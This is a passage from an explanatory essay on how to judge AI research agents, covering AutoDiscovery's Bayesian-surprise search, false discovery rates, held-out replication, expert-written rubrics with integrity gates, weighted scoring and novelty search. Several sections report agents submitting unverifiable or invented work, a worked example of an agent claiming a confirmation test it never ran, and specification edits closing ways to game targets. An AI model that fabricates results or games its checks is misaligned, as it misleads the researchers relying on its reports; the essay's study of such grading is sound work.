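Because the posterior pools both rounds of votes, confident beliefs are hard to overturn. A belief that starts above 0.5 crosses that threshold only if at most half of all the votes are "true". After 8 "true" votes out of 10, the second round can contain no more than 2. After a unanimous "true" first round, it can contain none, and even then the posterior is Beta(11, 11), whose mean is exactly 0.5, so the result counts only because the rule includes ties. If the first round splits five to five, a six-to-four vote in the second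 is enough.

This is an odd way to treat a result that refutes something everyone was sure of, since it might be the most important result in the run. Agarwal and colleagues pool the two rounds of votes because the model's beliefs change too easily. In one test, GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After they showed it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradictory ones, its votes fell to 0.51, as if its initial belief had no effect. Pooling the two rounds gave 0.74, which seems a more sensible response to evenly balanced evidence.

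However, pooling also fixes how much the evidence counts. An analysis of 80 brain donors and an analysis of 20,000 adults each get 30 votes, so the size of the study affects the result only if the model considers it when reading the output. A revised version of AutoDiscovery from February 2026 lets researchers set the weight of the evidence. It also replaces the true-or-false votes with five grades, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that is only moderately confident may otherwise answer "true" nearly every time. It measures surprise by the change in the mean instead of the divergence.

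### Searching for surprises

Each new hypothesis in AutoDiscovery's tree grows out of an earlier one, and the model that proposes it sees the results along that branch. To decide where to grow the tree next, the system uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programmers developed for games such as Go. It gives each branch this score:

score = (surprises in the branch / tests in the branch) + C · √(2 ln(tests under the parent) / tests in the branch)

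The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, the second favours branches the agent has hardly explored, and the constant C sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the agent has run 20 tests about sleep, 8 of them surprising, and 5 about medicines, 1 of them surprising. With C = 1 and 25 tests in total, sleep scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 and medicines score 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33. The agent goes back to medicines, despite their lower rate of surprises, because five tests give little evidence about what that branch might contain. With C = 0 it would keep testing sleep. After each experiment, the system updates the counts up the tree to the root. It also limits how many children a hypothesis can have until the search has visited it often enough, which stops a single node from using up the budget.

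In the original version, each surprise adds 1 to the count, however large the divergence. The sleep example, with a divergence of 2.43 nats, would earn the agent the same reward as a belief that barely crossed 0.5. The revised version gives graded rewards.

When limited to 500 hypotheses per dataset, the system found 5 to 29% more results that counted as surprising than the other search methods Agarwal and colleagues tried. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets, which covered biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. The other methods included proposing every hypothesis independently and always extending the branch with the best record. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, always extending the best branch did just as well within the same limit.

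The same score guided the search and measured its success, so these results show that the search is good at finding whatever scores as surprising, but they cannot show that the score measures the right things.

### What people thought of the results

To test whether people would be surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues took 1,620 hypotheses from searches that used four different rewards on four datasets. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field rated each hypothesis.

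| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked whether it is surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked whether it is interested | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked whether it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence that computing surprise works better than asking a model whether something is surprising. When the same kind of model was asked directly, the search found hypotheses that rarely surprised people. Comparing votes before and after the evidence raised the share that surprised people to 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.71).

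Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Bayesian surprise rewards only results that contradict the model's expectations, while a model asked what is interesting may choose a hypothesis that the data then confirm, as everyone expected. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people and the model expect the same things, and to a large extent they did.

The raters were also less expert than the abstract's phrase "domain experts" suggests. They came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and some knew little about the dataset they were given. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The score was 0.62 among the raters who knew the field best, and 0.64 and 0.66 in the other two familiarity groups. The overall score of 0.67 is higher than all three. An ordinary average of the groups could not produce that, and Agarwal and colleagues do not explain it.

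The survey asked raters how strongly they believed each hypothesis but did not ask how they felt about the result, so the surprise score presumably compares their beliefs with the outcome of the experiment. If so, the score cannot distinguish a discovery from a convincing mistake, because a rater who correctly believed a hypothesis would count as surprised whenever a faulty analysis rejected it.

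In the other two columns, average interest ranged only from 0.73 to 0.76 and average utility from 0.78 to 0.80, and Bayesian surprise was not the best on either. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too subjective to make good rewards. They may be right, but the ratings fit a simpler explanation equally well, that surprising hypotheses were no more interesting or useful than the rest. The raters also judged whether it would be useful to know if each hypothesis was true, so they were judging questions more than findings. The study does not prove that searching for surprise yields more valuable results, which is the claim that matters most for this objective.

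### When the surprise comes from ignorance

A result can score as surprising simply because the model had little knowledge of the subject. In an example from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), a system searching breast cancer data found that patients with mutations in one gene, PIK3CA, had mutations in another, TP53, less often than chance would predict. The model's belief rose from 0.50, which favors neither side, to 0.82. Cancer specialists working with the team found the pattern striking. Their reaction is better evidence that the result was surprising than the score is, because a model can start at 0.50 even when oncologists already have an opinion.

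The search may even favor topics on which the model is badly informed. If a model's beliefs were well calibrated, about one in ten of the hypotheses it held with 90% confidence would turn out false, and it couldn't predict which. If confident beliefs keep failing in one branch of the search, the model's general understanding of that topic is probably wrong. Sometimes the whole field shares the misunderstanding and the agent has found something important, but at other times the right answer is already in a textbook.

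Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising a model is only a proxy for novelty to people. They expect the gap between the two to close as models improve, especially models that can look things up, and they suggest including published literature when measuring surprise. This would help, since GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and a newer one with access to a database of papers would be much better informed. But it would still need the unpublished knowledge that specialists in a small field take for granted.

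The agent can also fail to account for its own findings. In the original system, the starting belief about each new hypothesis comes from the model alone, even after hundreds of experiments. If the agent finds that short sleep predicts weight gain in women, it may still count the same result in women over fifty as a surprise. Amayuelas and colleagues make the related point that AutoDiscovery stores its results in the tree and never updates the model.

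Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how much this matters. They repeated the first vote after showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their outcomes. In a run of 200 experiments, this reduced the number of surprises, originally about 85, by about 32, or 37%. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original total. Specialists in neuroscience and social science reviewed a sample of the surprises and judged that earlier findings would already have been informative for 29.5% of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% of 32 in social science.

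Rewarding only results that were still surprising after the model had been shown earlier findings made no difference to how many such results the agent found. Changing which hypotheses the agent tested did increase the number. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier findings already shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, prefers hypotheses least like those tested before, and removes near-duplicates as it goes. Together these changes produced about 31% more results that were still surprising. The team acknowledges that the 0.2 cutoff may also exclude a hypothesis whose first evidence was weak and which should therefore be tested again.

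### Surprises that teach little

Many of AutoDiscovery's surprises come from hypotheses that its own agent invented and the data then rejected. *StatefulDiscovery* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) examines a run on hurricane data that tested whether storms with more feminine names did more harm. The most surprising hypothesis was that the femininity of a name had a U-shaped relationship with property damage. The model's belief in it fell from 0.73 to 0.26, but probably no one held this belief before the agent suggested it. An agent can collect such surprises by proposing plausible relationships that turn out not to exist.

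Their own system investigated the same data as a set of connected questions. It concluded that the apparent link between names and deaths was a historical artefact, because the storms of the 1960s had only female names and several were catastrophic. This explains how the pattern arose and why similar analyses of the data would go wrong. Chen and colleagues say AutoDiscovery's score measures a change in a model's beliefs, which need not change anyone's understanding of the phenomenon.

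They also compared several agents on 40 datasets, using another language model to judge the claims. It rated 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims as both well supported and valuable, compared with 12.3% of 381 claims from a plain coding agent with no search strategy and 24.5% of 261 from their own system. The gap between AutoDiscovery and the plain agent could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that searching for surprise produced better claims than simply asking an agent to explore. However, each agent got only 40 runs of code, less than a tenth of the number at which AutoDiscovery's tree search had shown its advantage, and the people running the test were promoting a competing system.

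*Toward an automated science of the mind* (Jagadish, Rmus et al., 2026) raises a similar objection to expected information gain. It calls the measure "myopic" for rewarding any experiment that tells two theories apart, even if the difference is of no scientific interest. For example, two theories of memory might disagree only about lists of exactly 47 words. An experiment with such lists would be highly informative about which theory was right, but psychologists would learn almost nothing about memory from it. The paper suggests combining several goals instead of relying on one number.

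One defense of surprise is that the problem lies in how AutoDiscovery represents beliefs. It treats each hypothesis as a separate question, so overturning a theory with a hundred consequences scores the same as overturning one isolated claim. An observer with connected beliefs would have to revise far more of them if the theory were overturned. Compression progress captures this difference in principle, since a law that explains many observations saves more space than a rule that covers one. But nobody has a practical way to write down all of a scientist's connected beliefs about sleep, diet and disease, and the 30 votes are popular with developers because they don't require it.

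### Noise

The ideal version of Bayesian surprise ignores random noise, but a research agent has limited data and can mistake chance variation for a real pattern. The risk is greatest in small groups. If the agent divides 20,000 adults by medicine, age and income until each group has 30 people, some groups will show large effects by chance. AutoDiscovery's instructions encourage the agent to propose experiments on subsets of the data because these lead to more unusual hypotheses.

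Noise has distorted other measures of scientific value too. *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design* (Carbone, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for automated instruments that explore a material without a target property to maximise. The score is high where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the measurement. In simulations, it mapped the boundaries between phases of a material roughly ten times more accurately than an evenly spaced grid of measurements. As the data became noisier, the score increasingly overvalued random fluctuations, because these also look like rapid change. The paper recommends comparing measurements in a way that noise does not affect. For a health dataset, the nearest equivalent is to require a minimum group size and report the uncertainty of every effect.

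Programming errors are harder to deal with, because a larger sample does not average them out. In a check of 175 experiments on one dataset, members of Agarwal's team judged that 98% of the implementations followed the plan. But selecting for surprise can make errors more common among the reported discoveries than among the experiments as a whole. Suppose 10 of 500 experiments contain a bug and every bug overturns the model's belief, while sound experiments do so 20% of the time. The agent would then report 98 genuine surprises and 10 caused by bugs, so bugs would account for 9% of the discoveries despite affecting only 2% of the experiments.

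### How many discoveries would be false

An agent that tests hundreds of hypotheses will produce false positives even if its code is perfect. Their number depends on how often the hypotheses are true.

Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses, of which 5%, or 25, are true. Its tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect 80% of real effects. They use the conventional 5% significance threshold, so 5% of the false hypotheses also pass. The agent finds 20 of the 25 real effects, but also reports about 24 of the 475 false ones, so 54% of its positive results are wrong. If only 1% of the hypotheses were true, 86% would be wrong.

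| | 5% of hypotheses true | 1% of hypotheses true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses among 500 | 25 | 5 |
| True hypotheses that pass | 20 | 4 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 23.75 | 24.75 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 54% | 86% |
| True hypotheses that pass a second test on new data | 16 | 3.2 |
| False hypotheses that pass a second test on new data | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Share still false after the second test | 7% | 28% |

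AutoDiscovery lets a language model judge the output and applies no fixed threshold, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not estimate AutoDiscovery's error rate. They still give a reason to worry about surprise in particular. If the model's beliefs are at all reliable, hypotheses it considers unlikely are true less often. An agent that looks for unexpected confirmations is therefore testing hypotheses like those in the right-hand column, where most positive results are false.

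Unexpected refutations have a similar problem. Suppose the model is 90% confident in each of 100 hypotheses, and 90 of them are true. At 80% power, the tests will miss 18 of the true ones. They will correctly find no effect for about 9.5 of the 10 false ones. If the model stops believing a hypothesis whenever its test finds no effect, about 65% of the beliefs it gives up will be true. Most of the surprises in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments were of this kind, with the model's belief going from supported to unsupported.

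Pooling the votes gives some protection, because reversing a confident belief takes a near-unanimous vote. But a language model's votes may well be unanimous when the table of results looks clear, and they aren't adjusted for the other 499 hypotheses the agent tested.

### Replication and held-out data

The simplest way to limit false discoveries across many tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 500 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0001, which removes nearly all false positives but also misses many real effects. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) proposes this rate as a key measure of reliability for programs that search for patterns in the behaviour of AI models, a task with the same structure.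 An agent that explores a health dataset could report its false discovery rate alongside its list of surprises.

A second test on data that the agent has not seen gives stronger protection. In the example above, it reduces the share of false results from 54% to 7%, but loses 4 of the 20 real effects. When only 1% of hypotheses are true, 28% of the results that pass both tests are still false, so a third test would be worthwhile.

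If no new data exist, the institute can hide half of its records from the agent and use them for the second test. This is less effective because each half is smaller. An effect that the full dataset would detect 80% of the time has only about a 51% chance of being detected in each half. About 6 of the 25 real effects would pass both tests, and 16% of the results that passed would be false. The institute also has to prevent the agent from repeatedly testing variations of a failed hypothesis on the hidden half, because those data would soon become part of the search.

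Held-out records from the same source share its faults. If a clinic recorded weight incorrectly for ten years, the error will be in both the held-out records and the rest, and a bug in the analysis code will produce the same false result on both. Data that someone else collected, preferably using a different kind of measurement, provide a much better check.

One of AutoDiscovery's findings has passed a check like that. Ai2 (2026) reports that the system searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a heavily studied collection of tumour data, and found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors had long thought provoked little immune response. Researchers at Ai2 and the health-care provider Providence found the same pattern in a separate group of patients. They also examined tumour samples in the laboratory and found T-cells, a type of immune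 cell, around the tumours. Ai2 concludes that immunotherapy for this cancer deserves broader investigation.

Ai2 is describing its own system here, and it does not mention how many other surprises the researchers pursued without success. By the end of May 2026, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with AutoDiscovery. One confirmed result shows that searching for surprise can lead to a finding that specialists consider important. To estimate how often it does, researchers would need to follow up a random sample of the surprises and a sample of hypotheses chosen in some other way.

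## Letting scientists set the question and the conditions of success

An agent that searches for surprises chooses its own questions, and many of its answers are about things nobody wanted to know. Scientists can avoid this by choosing the question themselves. Before the agent starts, they also write down the conditions a successful answer must meet, and a program or another model checks the result against these conditions.

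Specialists know things that neither published reviews nor a language model's beliefs contain, such as which experiments their colleagues have tried and quietly dropped. Under this approach, a specialist decides what is important before the agent has produced anything that might sway the decision. The machine gets narrower questions that it can answer, such as whether a number in the abstract appears in the logs. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes this as replacing the question of whether a paper is good science with the question of whether the work is honest, complete and up to the standard a specialist set.

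At the public-health institute, a sleep researcher might ask whether short sleep comes before or after weight gain. She could require the agent to use repeated measurements of the same people, account for shift work and confirm the result in records she has held back. The agent could not meet those conditions by reporting that people with larger waists weigh more.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a fixed target

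People set the targets for AI's largest successes of 2026, and machines checked the results. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. Their work produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could check a proof that long by reading it, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, so Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, which a computer can check.

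The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

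Mathematicians had long ago settled that the question was important, so nobody had to judge whether the proof was interesting, and nobody had to follow it either. Experts mainly contributed one short formal statement to the check, but an error in that statement could have made all 17 million lines useless.

Few fields can check results automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) points out that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. It proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Computational science falls between the two fields, because a program can rerun the experiments but no proof checker can determine whether they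 answer the question.

### Fifteen questions from ten scientists

Lee and colleagues tested the approach in computational science. They recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories, and asked each to propose follow-ups to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and a good one would merit publication. The scientists proposed 15 open problems in areas such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. Eight start from papers published in 2024 or earlier, and seven from work submitted in 2026.

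For each problem, the agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a task specification. The specification sets out the research direction, what the agent must keep fixed and what it may design. It also lists the success conditions, the files to submit, the rules of conduct and the available computing power. The agent must return a paper, its code and the logs.

One of the problems concerns software that decides where an X-ray instrument should measure next. The agent has to invent a strategy that reconstructs five test functions with fewer measurements than two existing strategies need. An early draft asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of the functions. The final version defines the best outcome as matching the final accuracy of both existing strategies with at most half the measurements, on at least four of the five functions. The agent must also use one procedure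 to choose settings for every function, because tuning them by hand would make the comparison unfair.

Lee and colleagues turned these conditions into two rubrics, which are lists of conditions that a grader marks one by one. The direction-specific rubric covers what the follow-up must deliver and establish. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make the work untrustworthy whatever its findings, such as results that don't trace to the logs. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first drafts of the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits.

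Some edits closed loopholes. In one project, the agent must reduce the number of random probes needed to train a model of the forces between atoms. The specification forbids switching off the part of training that uses the probes, or moving that part to an earlier stage where the probes aren't counted. It also states every condition in the rubrics, so an agent can't fail because of a hidden requirement.

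Each submission must meet three conditions:

1. Integrity: the work contains no fabrication or unverifiable claims.
2. Completeness: the paper, code and records contain everything the grader needs.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the success conditions that the scientist set.

For condition k, the score is the fraction of its rubric items that the submission passes:

pₖ = items passed / items in condition k

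Gₖ = 1 if pₖ = 1, and 0 otherwise

V = G₁ · G₂ · G₃

A submission is valid only if V = 1, so one failed item makes it invalid. An agent's main score is the share of its submissions that are valid. Lee and colleagues also report scores under a more lenient rule, which passes a condition when the submission meets at least 90% of that condition's items.

### No valid submission in 135

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had no time limit and could search the internet. For six of the problems, they also had eight high-end graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it for up to five rounds so that it could review and improve its work. The runs averaged about 14 hours.

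| Agent | Submissions | Passed integrity | Passed completeness | Passed sufficiency | Direction-specific items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Six other agents | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.3–71.0% |
| Total | 135 | 21 | 1 | 0 | |

The other six were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The integrity counts depend on an automated judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the competing models. They include careless mismatches between paper and code as well as invented work.

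No submission was valid, partly because the rule was strict. The grader found inadequate files or records in 128 of the 135 submissions, and any such gap makes a submission invalid. One example is the lack of a plan timestamped before the experiments. Only 83 submissions missed the scientific targets, so the other 52 failed for different reasons. Under the lenient grading, 12 submissions met the scientists' success conditions.

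A long list of conditions is also hard to meet in full, even for a fairly capable agent. Suppose a rubric has 40 items and an agent has an 84% chance of passing each, close to GPT-6 Astra's average. If the items were independent, the agent would pass all 40 about once in a thousand attempts.

But paperwork doesn't explain everything. In one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a better way to describe the surroundings of an atom in simulations of metals. Its method beat the older one in one test, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three additional metals. The agent acknowledged that it had missed its targets, but wrote the paper anyway. Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour in 34 of the 64 runs they inspected. In those runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then either documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution.

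A report that honestly describes a failed method still fails on sufficiency. That suits a laboratory that needs a working method, but one that wants to know whether the idea can work at all should count a well-supported "no" as a success when it writes the conditions.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the 135 failed submissions fit an argument by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, so they think these tests miss the open-ended work, where AI is weaker. In their own first trials, agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

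If they are right, progress on problems like the Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to how an agent would handle an instruction to find something worth knowing. Developers might also be tempted to give agents only questions whose answers are easy to check, whether or not those questions matter most.

Comparing the two cases exaggerates the gap, though, because Alpöge guided the work on the proof, while Lee and colleagues' agents worked alone. The proof is also one celebrated success from an unknown number of attempts at hard problems, whereas the benchmark results include every failure.

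Showing that the gap is growing would require measurements over time, and Lee and colleagues' results include some evidence of progress on open-ended tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 60.2% of direction-specific items, Opus 5 passed 66.8%, and Opus 5.5 passed 80.0%. However, these tasks already had written conditions, which makes them more verifiable than the tasks that most worry Kapoor and colleagues. Writing conditions may narrow the gap by making part of an open-ended task verifiable.

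### Gates and weighted sums

Lee and colleagues' three conditions are gates, meaning that a result must pass all three before anything else about it earns credit. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, in which strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's claims with a weighted sum. The agent gets a neutral research goal and data from a published study, but not the study's conclusions, and decides what to claim. A language model then grades each claim on 29 items in six dimensions, giving full, half or no credit for each item. Evidence auditability, which covers whether a reader can trace and reproduce the claim from the analysis, is worth 45 of the 100 points. Robustness and control testing are worth 15 each, novelty and generalisation to other datasets 10 each, and falsifiability 5.

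They combine the claims from one task as follows:

R = 0.60·S₁ + 0.20·S₂ + yield bonus + reference bonus − penalty

S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two best distinct claims. The yield bonus gives 4 points for the first claim that scores at least 40 and 2 points for each of the next three. The reference bonus gives up to 10 points for matching the original study's hidden findings. The penalty subtracts 5 points, up to 10 in total, for each claim the agent still asserts even though its own results or a recalculation clearly contradict it.

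The cap on the yield bonus stops an agent from winning just by submitting more and more claims. Leaving aside the reference bonus and the penalty, four claims of 40 points each would score 24 + 8 + 10 = 42, and four hundred such claims would score the same. But the cap doesn't entirely remove the reward for quantity. An agent with a single 60-point claim would score 36 + 4 = 40, slightly less than an agent with four barely adequate 40-point claims.

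Yang and colleagues tested four coding agents built on the same mid-range model, with one run per task. The average scores fell between 58.4 and 60.3. The agents earned 78–81% of the points for auditability and 83–87% for novelty, but only 11–16% for control testing and 9–14% for robustness. They earned almost no points for checking claims on other data, partly because some tasks supplied no suitable data. A total near 60 therefore doesn't show how rarely the agents tested whether a simpler explanation would be enough.

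A sum can also let an exciting report win despite a fabrication. Suppose the health institute receives two reports. One finds that people who sleep less gain slightly more weight, which is sound but already known. The other finds that people who take a common blood-pressure medicine develop dementia half as often, which nobody has reported before. That pattern is in the data, but the agent also claims to have confirmed it in a second set of records, a test it never ran.

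The table uses Yang and colleagues' weights for both reports. For the invented test, the judge gives the medicine report half credit on two auditability items: whether the analyses ran as reported (6 points) and whether every claim traces back to a result (4 points).

| Dimension | Maximum | Sleep report | Medicine report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence auditability | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Robustness | 15 | 3 | 3 |
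| Control testing | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-dataset generalisation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Falsifiability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 100 | 57 | 58 |
| Weighted sum behind an integrity gate | 100 | 57 | 0 |

The medicine report wins when the points are summed because its novelty earns it 6 points and its fabrication loses it only 5. The separate penalty would not apply, because the test never took place and so no result contradicts it. A stricter judge might give no credit for the first of the two items, and the report would then lose by 55 to 57. If the institute doubled the points for novelty, the report would win again, by 65 to 61. With an integrity gate, it scores zero in every case.

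The gate is the better rule here because a reader who learns that one test was invented has reason to distrust all the others, however novel the paper is. But a missing figure label does little damage to the rest of a paper, so other strengths can reasonably outweigh it.

Gates also have drawbacks, mainly that they magnify grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of items, a gate with 40 items would reject a perfect submission about a third of the time. Gates also make a poor training reward when no submission passes. All 135 submissions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark would earn the same zero, even though some came much closer than others. A laboratory could use a short integrity gate and then score the submissions that pass by the share of the scientist's conditions they meet. That would reject 114 of the submissions and still rank the other 21.

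### Discoveries nobody foresaw

A rubric cannot include a discovery that nobody has imagined, so an agent that follows one may ignore the most important thing it comes across. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed to resolve it but produced a different new result as a by-product. Claude suggested that a human number theorist check the result, and two of the company's mathematicians then worked out how it related to previous research. That result would have earned no credit under a rubric that rewarded only a proof of the hypothesis.

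The objection is weaker when the conditions specify how to find an answer but not what the answer should be. About half of Lee and colleagues' problems are exploratory in this sense. In some, the agent has to find where a method fails, or how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. The agent must work out which experiment would answer the question, and there is no single number to improve.

One exploratory problem asks the agent to explain why a large difference between colours looks smaller than the sum of the small steps that make it up. The agent has to test whether this effect follows the signals of the eye's cone cells. The draft compared the cone explanation with only one alternative. The final version requires five, all fitted with matched complexity, and the verdict must use whichever performs best. The paper must also explain what it would mean if an alternative fitted equally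 well. A submission could pass whether or not the cone explanation was supported, and nobody needed to know the answer to write these conditions.

Yang and colleagues leave even more open. Their 29 items apply to any claim the agent makes about the data, including a null result or a limit on where an effect holds. Recovering the original study's findings is worth at most 10 points. But someone still chose the dataset and the research goal. An agent that found something remarkable outside that scope would need a way to report it to a person. The institute could allow each paper one unscored page for this.

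### The supply of questions

Ten scientists produced 15 problems, and each specification needed more than seven edits on average. AutoDiscovery can test 500 hypotheses on a single dataset without consulting anyone. If every question needs this much expert attention, agents could soon answer questions faster than people can write them.

For now, the agents are the bottleneck. Nine agents spent more than 1,900 hours on the 15 questions without producing a valid submission, and one good question can justify far more work than that. Scientists also would not have to write every condition from scratch, since the integrity rules could largely be reused across projects and a model can draft the rest.

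The shortage will matter more once agents regularly succeed. The choice of experts also limits which questions get asked. Each scientist in the study proposed a follow-up to their own work, which ensured that they understood the problem but probably favoured topics they already had a stake in. Questions from a young field with few established specialists, or questions that would embarrass existing specialists, might never be proposed.

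### Whether the conditions capture importance

A result that meets every condition is acceptable to the scientist who wrote the conditions, but it is not necessarily important. Lee and colleagues call their conditions necessary and do not present them as a measure of scientific merit. A result's importance depends mainly on the choice of question, and even a good question can receive a correct answer that teaches little.

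The researchers measured this limit by asking scientists to read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had produced them. The scientists gave 41 judgements about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered all 41, and the automated verdict agreed every time. The rubrics also covered 125 of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists listed as reviewers, and the verdict agreed on 104.

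Agreement was much lower when the authors compared the scientific quality and impact of the follow-ups with those of their own papers. The rubrics covered 55 of the authors' 73 criticisms, and the verdict matched on 35 of the 73, just under half. The sample is small, and the exercise mostly tests whether the rubrics catch faults. It could not show whether they would recognise excellent work, because there were no valid submissions to grade.

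In the project on simulating metals, for example, two rubric items covered how well the paper drew on earlier research. The judge rated both highly because the paper compared its method with many others. The scientist agreed that it made these comparisons but objected that they summarised earlier work without explaining why the new method was designed the way it was. Another scientist complained that a paper did not tell a story or guide the reader through its findings.

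Lee and colleagues leave such judgements to expert review, but they suggest turning some of the criticisms into new rubric items as agents improve and new kinds of failure appear. The scientists would then revise their conditions in response to what the agents produced.

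## Keeping several goals, or letting goals change

Scientists who revise their conditions after reading an agent's work change the goal partway through the project. Some researchers think every open-ended search should work this way, because nobody knows enough at the start to choose the right target. Others would give the agent several goals and never merge them into one score.

### Steps that do not resemble the goal

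Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps needed to reach them. A search program normally rewards whatever looks closest to its goal, but the steps toward a great discovery may look nothing like the discovery. Humans descend from flatworms, but a breeder who tried to produce a human by keeping the most human-like worms would have failed. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if choosing whatever scores higher leads to a dead end. A Chinese finger trap is a simple example, because pulling your fingers apart tightens it and you have to push them together to escape.

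Their best evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing among random variations and could continue from pictures others published. Users produced recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else. People who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often failed. Woolley and Stanley set finished images as targets for the same algorithm, and it could not effectively reproduce them (*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*).

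*Beyond hill climbing* (Air Street Press, 2026) reports a 2026 talk in which Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, applied the argument to research agents. In her example, someone who wanted a personal computer in the 1800s would not have got one by improving the abacus. Computers needed the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals. She also quoted a book by Stanley and Lehman: "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Taken literally, that is false, since the Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel because they wanted to build an aeroplane. Examples like the vacuum tube are also chosen with hindsight, and few people remember the curiosities that led to nothing useful.

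A fixed target also misleads a search in this way only if the search rewards apparent closeness to the target. Lean accepts or rejects a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and gives no partial credit. Alpöge and Claude still had to judge which partial results were promising, but they had no misleading score to follow.

### Novelty search, step by step

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested an algorithm that ignores the goal when it decides what to keep. Its candidates were small neural networks, each steering a simulated robot through a maze. Novelty search repeats four steps:

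1. It runs each candidate and records its behaviour, which in the maze is the place where the robot stops.
2. It measures how far this behaviour is from the k most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The average distance is the novelty score.
3. It adds the behaviour to the archive if the score is above a threshold, so later candidates gain little by repeating it.
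4. It copies the highest-scoring candidates with random changes and starts again.

The score for a behaviour x is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2. One that stops 10, 12 and 14 units away scores 12, even if it is further from the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to determine when to stop.

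In a maze full of dead ends near the exit, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm succeeded in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the exit instead of novelty, and in 4 of 40 when it selected candidates at random. In an easier maze, rewarding either novelty or closeness always worked, but novelty needed about a third as many trials.

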